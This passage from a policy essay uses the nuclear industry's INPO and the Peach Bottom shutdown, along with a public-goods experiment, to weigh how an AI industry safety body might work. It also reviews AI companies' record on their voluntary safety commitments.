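American nuclear operators built a much stricter body. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and within months the utilities that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which all of them joined. Joseph Rees studied it in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), whose title reflects the companies' fear that one more serious accident anywhere could end nuclear power nationwide.

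INPO's main tool is the plant inspection. A team of roughly 15 to 20 people spends about two weeks at a plant, usually every 18 to 24 months. Some are INPO employees and others are engineers and operators on loan from other utilities. They watch people work in the control room, follow maintenance crews and read records. The staff on loan are hard to fool because they do the same jobs at their own plants, and they take good ideas back with them. At the end, the team discusses its findings with the plant's managers and then with the company's chief executive.

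INPO also grades each plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It keeps the grades from the public but shows them to chief executives at an annual meeting, so they all see whose plants did badly. Rees thought the embarrassment this caused was powerful. The executives knew one another, and each had good reason to be angry with a colleague who was endangering all of them.

Financial pressure reinforces the embarrassment. The utilities own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its customers to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. If an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, federal law requires the owners of every other large reactor in the country to contribute to the compensation.

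INPO can turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can fine a company or close its plant. King and Lenox recount that Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They add that INPO had twice chosen to show the NRC INPO's assessment of a plant, and that in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown. INPO's members know that it can share its assessments this way, though it seldom needs to.

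Safety did improve, with unplanned emergency shutdowns falling from about seven per reactor in 1980 to one or two by 1990. It is unknown how much INPO contributed, because the NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island and the operators gained experience. Since every operator joined at about the same time, there is no group of non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger chose to study the chemical industry partly because most such programmes have this problem.

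INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid. The damage had been growing for years, and neither INPO's teams nor the government's inspectors had caught it.

### Peach Bottom, 1987–88

The best-known test of INPO's influence came at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO's teams had criticised the plant repeatedly during the 1980s, and the company's executives had done little in response. In March 1987 the NRC received a tip that operators were sleeping on duty. Its investigators concluded that control-room staff, especially on the night shift, had slept or otherwise neglected their work for at least five months. Some had played video games. Their supervisors knew and let it continue. On 31 March the NRC ordered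 the company to shut the plant down.

The company's first recovery plan focused on the operators and on conditions at the plant. The NRC objected that it did not adequately address the managers at headquarters, who had ignored the problem or failed to notice it. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the company a harsher assessment, which soon became public. He called the plant an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and blamed the company's senior management.

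The company's president and chief executive had both left by the end of the spring. They lost their jobs for letting the problem go on and then failing to fix it, although neither had slept at the controls and no agency had fined them.

In August 1988 the NRC fined more than 30 current and former operators, generally between $500 and $1,000 each. The fines were small for people who had slept while in charge of a nuclear reactor, but they were not trivial, because they were public and came from the agency that licensed the operators. The NRC had rarely fined individual operators before. The company also retrained its operators.

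The company itself paid $1.25 million, then the largest fine the NRC had imposed. The shutdown cost it far more. It had to find other sources of electricity until the first reactor restarted in the spring of 1989 and the second later that year. Three other utilities that owned shares in the plant sued Philadelphia Electric over their losses, and it settled in 1992 for about $131 million, more than 100 times the fine.

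INPO's supporters can fairly say that it focused on the right people, the company's executives. A regulator acting alone might have punished the operators, fined the company and accepted the first recovery plan, although the NRC had its own doubts about that plan. But INPO had known for years that the plant was badly run, and its private criticism and poor grades did not get the executives to fix it. They began to lose their jobs only after the government had closed the plant. A company that can ignore its peers' disapproval also needs to face an outside body that can penalize it.

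The case also depended on someone willing to report sleeping colleagues. INPO's teams visited every year or two and announced their visits in advance, so they would presumably not have caught operators asleep.

### A choice between groups with and without penalties

Utilities could not easily leave INPO. Companies that can choose between a strict body and a lenient one may not pick the strict one at first, but a laboratory experiment suggests that they might eventually. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2006), 84 students played a game for money over 30 rounds, in groups of 12.

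At the start of each round, every player chose one of two groups. Each player then received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into their group's common fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members, including those who had contributed nothing. If all 12 players joined one group and contributed everything, each would receive 32 tokens. But a player in that group would get back only about 0.13 tokens for each token she contributed, so she would earn the most by keeping all her tokens and taking a share of what the others contributed.

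Once everyone had contributed, players in one of the groups could see what each member had given and spend tokens to punish or reward them. Each token spent on punishment took three tokens from the person punished, and each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one. The other group had no punishments or rewards. After each round, players saw how much people in both groups had earned.

Only about a third of the players chose the group with penalties in the first round. Their contributions averaged about 13 tokens each, compared with about 7 in the other group. Over time, contributions rose to nearly 20 in the group with penalties and fell to almost nothing in the other. Players noticed the difference in earnings and moved, and by the end more than 90% had chosen the group with penalties. Many who had contributed little before moving contributed a great deal immediately afterwards. Once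 nearly everybody was contributing, the players seldom had to punish anyone.

An AI body could take some encouragement from this, since most companies may at first dislike a strict body that they would later prefer. But the game differs from the AI industry in several ways that favour penalties:

- Every player could see every contribution, so the chance of detection was 100%. A company can hide a skipped test.
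- A player who stayed outside the strict group got nothing from its fund. A developer outside an AI body would still benefit if the body's members made the public trust AI more.
- Players could change groups every round at no cost, and their mistakes hurt nobody outside the game.
- A token spent on punishment always did three tokens of damage. An AI body might spend a fortune on lawyers and find that its target hardly noticed.

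People also sometimes punish the wrong person. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports on a similar game, without the choice of groups, played in 16 cities around the world. In some cities, players often punished the people who had contributed most, perhaps in revenge, and penalties did little to raise contributions there. Rival AI companies might do the same if they could penalise each other directly, which is another reason to let outsiders decide on penalties.

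### How AI companies have kept their promises

AI companies have made safety promises since 2023 without any organization that could punish them for breaking one. Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on the eight commitments the White House negotiated. They broke each commitment into specific actions and looked for public evidence that each company had taken them.

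The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. Companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. These low scores cast some doubt on the idea that developers will guard their models out of self-interest, but the researchers could give credit only for what companies had disclosed. A sensible company does not publish all the details of its security, so a zero could mean either poor security or discretion. The scores reliably measure how much outsiders can check, and outsiders can check very little about security.

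The study also had no comparison group. Some companies would have tested their models for dangerous abilities without promising to, so the scores cannot show what difference the promises made.

Other researchers have graded the safety frameworks in which developers say how they will handle dangerous models. Twelve companies had published one by 2025, many of them after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave no company better than a C+ in its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025.

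These low marks show that companies left to write their own rules have written fairly undemanding ones, not that they broke their promises. Stelling and colleagues judged the text of the frameworks, and a company could follow a weak framework perfectly. The Institute's grades cover a wider range of conduct, but they reflect its panel's opinion of good practice, which many people in the industry would disagree with.

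From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up with them. A new version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

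Anthropic changed the policy openly before it required the company to stop, so it did not break its promise. It also added regular reports on the risks of its models, and METR later publicly criticised one of these reports. But no other company had committed to pause as well, and no outside body could make Anthropic keep its promise. As competition increased, keeping the promise would have put Anthropic at a greater disadvantage, while the penalty for dropping it remained a few days of bad press. A single company's pledge was always likely to end this way, however sincerely its staff had meant it.

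### What AI companies share with nuclear operators

INPO is the most attractive model for people who want a strong industry body, so the table compares its circumstances with those of frontier developers.

| Condition | Nuclear operators in the 1980s | Frontier developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | One accident could have ended the industry | A serious incident brings suspicion on everyone, but demand keeps growing |
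| Shared costs | Every reactor owner helps pay for a large accident | Each company pays for its own |
| Competition | Mostly regional monopolies with regulated prices | An intense race for customers and capability |
| Regulator in reserve | Can close any plant | No agency licenses models, though export controls have once made a company disable one |
| Insurance | An insurer owned by the utilities uses INPO's grades | No equivalent |
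| Peer inspection | Every plant, on a regular schedule | Outside evaluators at some companies, by agreement |
| Agreed measures of safety | Emergency shutdowns, radiation doses, equipment failures | Few, and still disputed |

The resemblance is closest in the first row. AI developers suffer for one another's mistakes, and their chief executives know each other well enough for embarrassment to influence them. King and Lenox thought the small number of nuclear companies helped INPO, and an AI body would have even fewer members.

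AI companies compete with each other more than nuclear utilities did. A utility in Georgia lost nothing by teaching a utility in Illinois how to run a safer reactor, because they had different customers. An AI developer that let a rival's engineers watch its staff work for two weeks would reveal its methods. An AI industry body could send its own employees instead, but it would lose the practical knowledge that INPO's borrowed engineers bring.

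Competition may be less of an obstacle than it seems, though. When American electricity markets opened up around 2000, companies that competed on price bought about half of the country's reactors. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared these with the reactors that stayed with regulated utilities and found that safety did not get worse after the sales and may have improved by some measures. By then INPO was 20 years old and the NRC could still close a plant, so her results do not show that INPO could have been founded in a competitive market. A power company also gains little from being first, since its electricity is the same as everyone else's, whereas a frontier developer that is first may win customers for years.

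The lack of a regulator seems a greater weakness. Peach Bottom's executives ignored INPO until the government shut their plant, and an AI executive today would have less to fear. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, its suspension orders would come closest to the NRC's power to shut plants, but a body such as SAFA would have to start without them.

An AI body could create some of the other conditions by contract. Members could buy insurance together and let the insurer see inspection results. They could also agree to each pay part of the damages, up to a fixed limit, if another member's model caused a disaster. Each developer would then have a direct financial reason to care about its rivals' testing, and to object if the body didn't penalize a rival that broke the rules. Developers would probably resist this agreement because they could have to pay for a rival's failure.

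Safety would be harder to measure at AI companies. INPO can grade a plant partly because reactors regularly have small failures, and a plant with many emergency shutdowns is plainly doing something wrong. AI companies have break-ins by AI agents, failed safeguards and missed tests, but they do not yet count them in the same way. A company that reported 12 incidents might be more careless than one that reported two, or it might just be looking harder for them.
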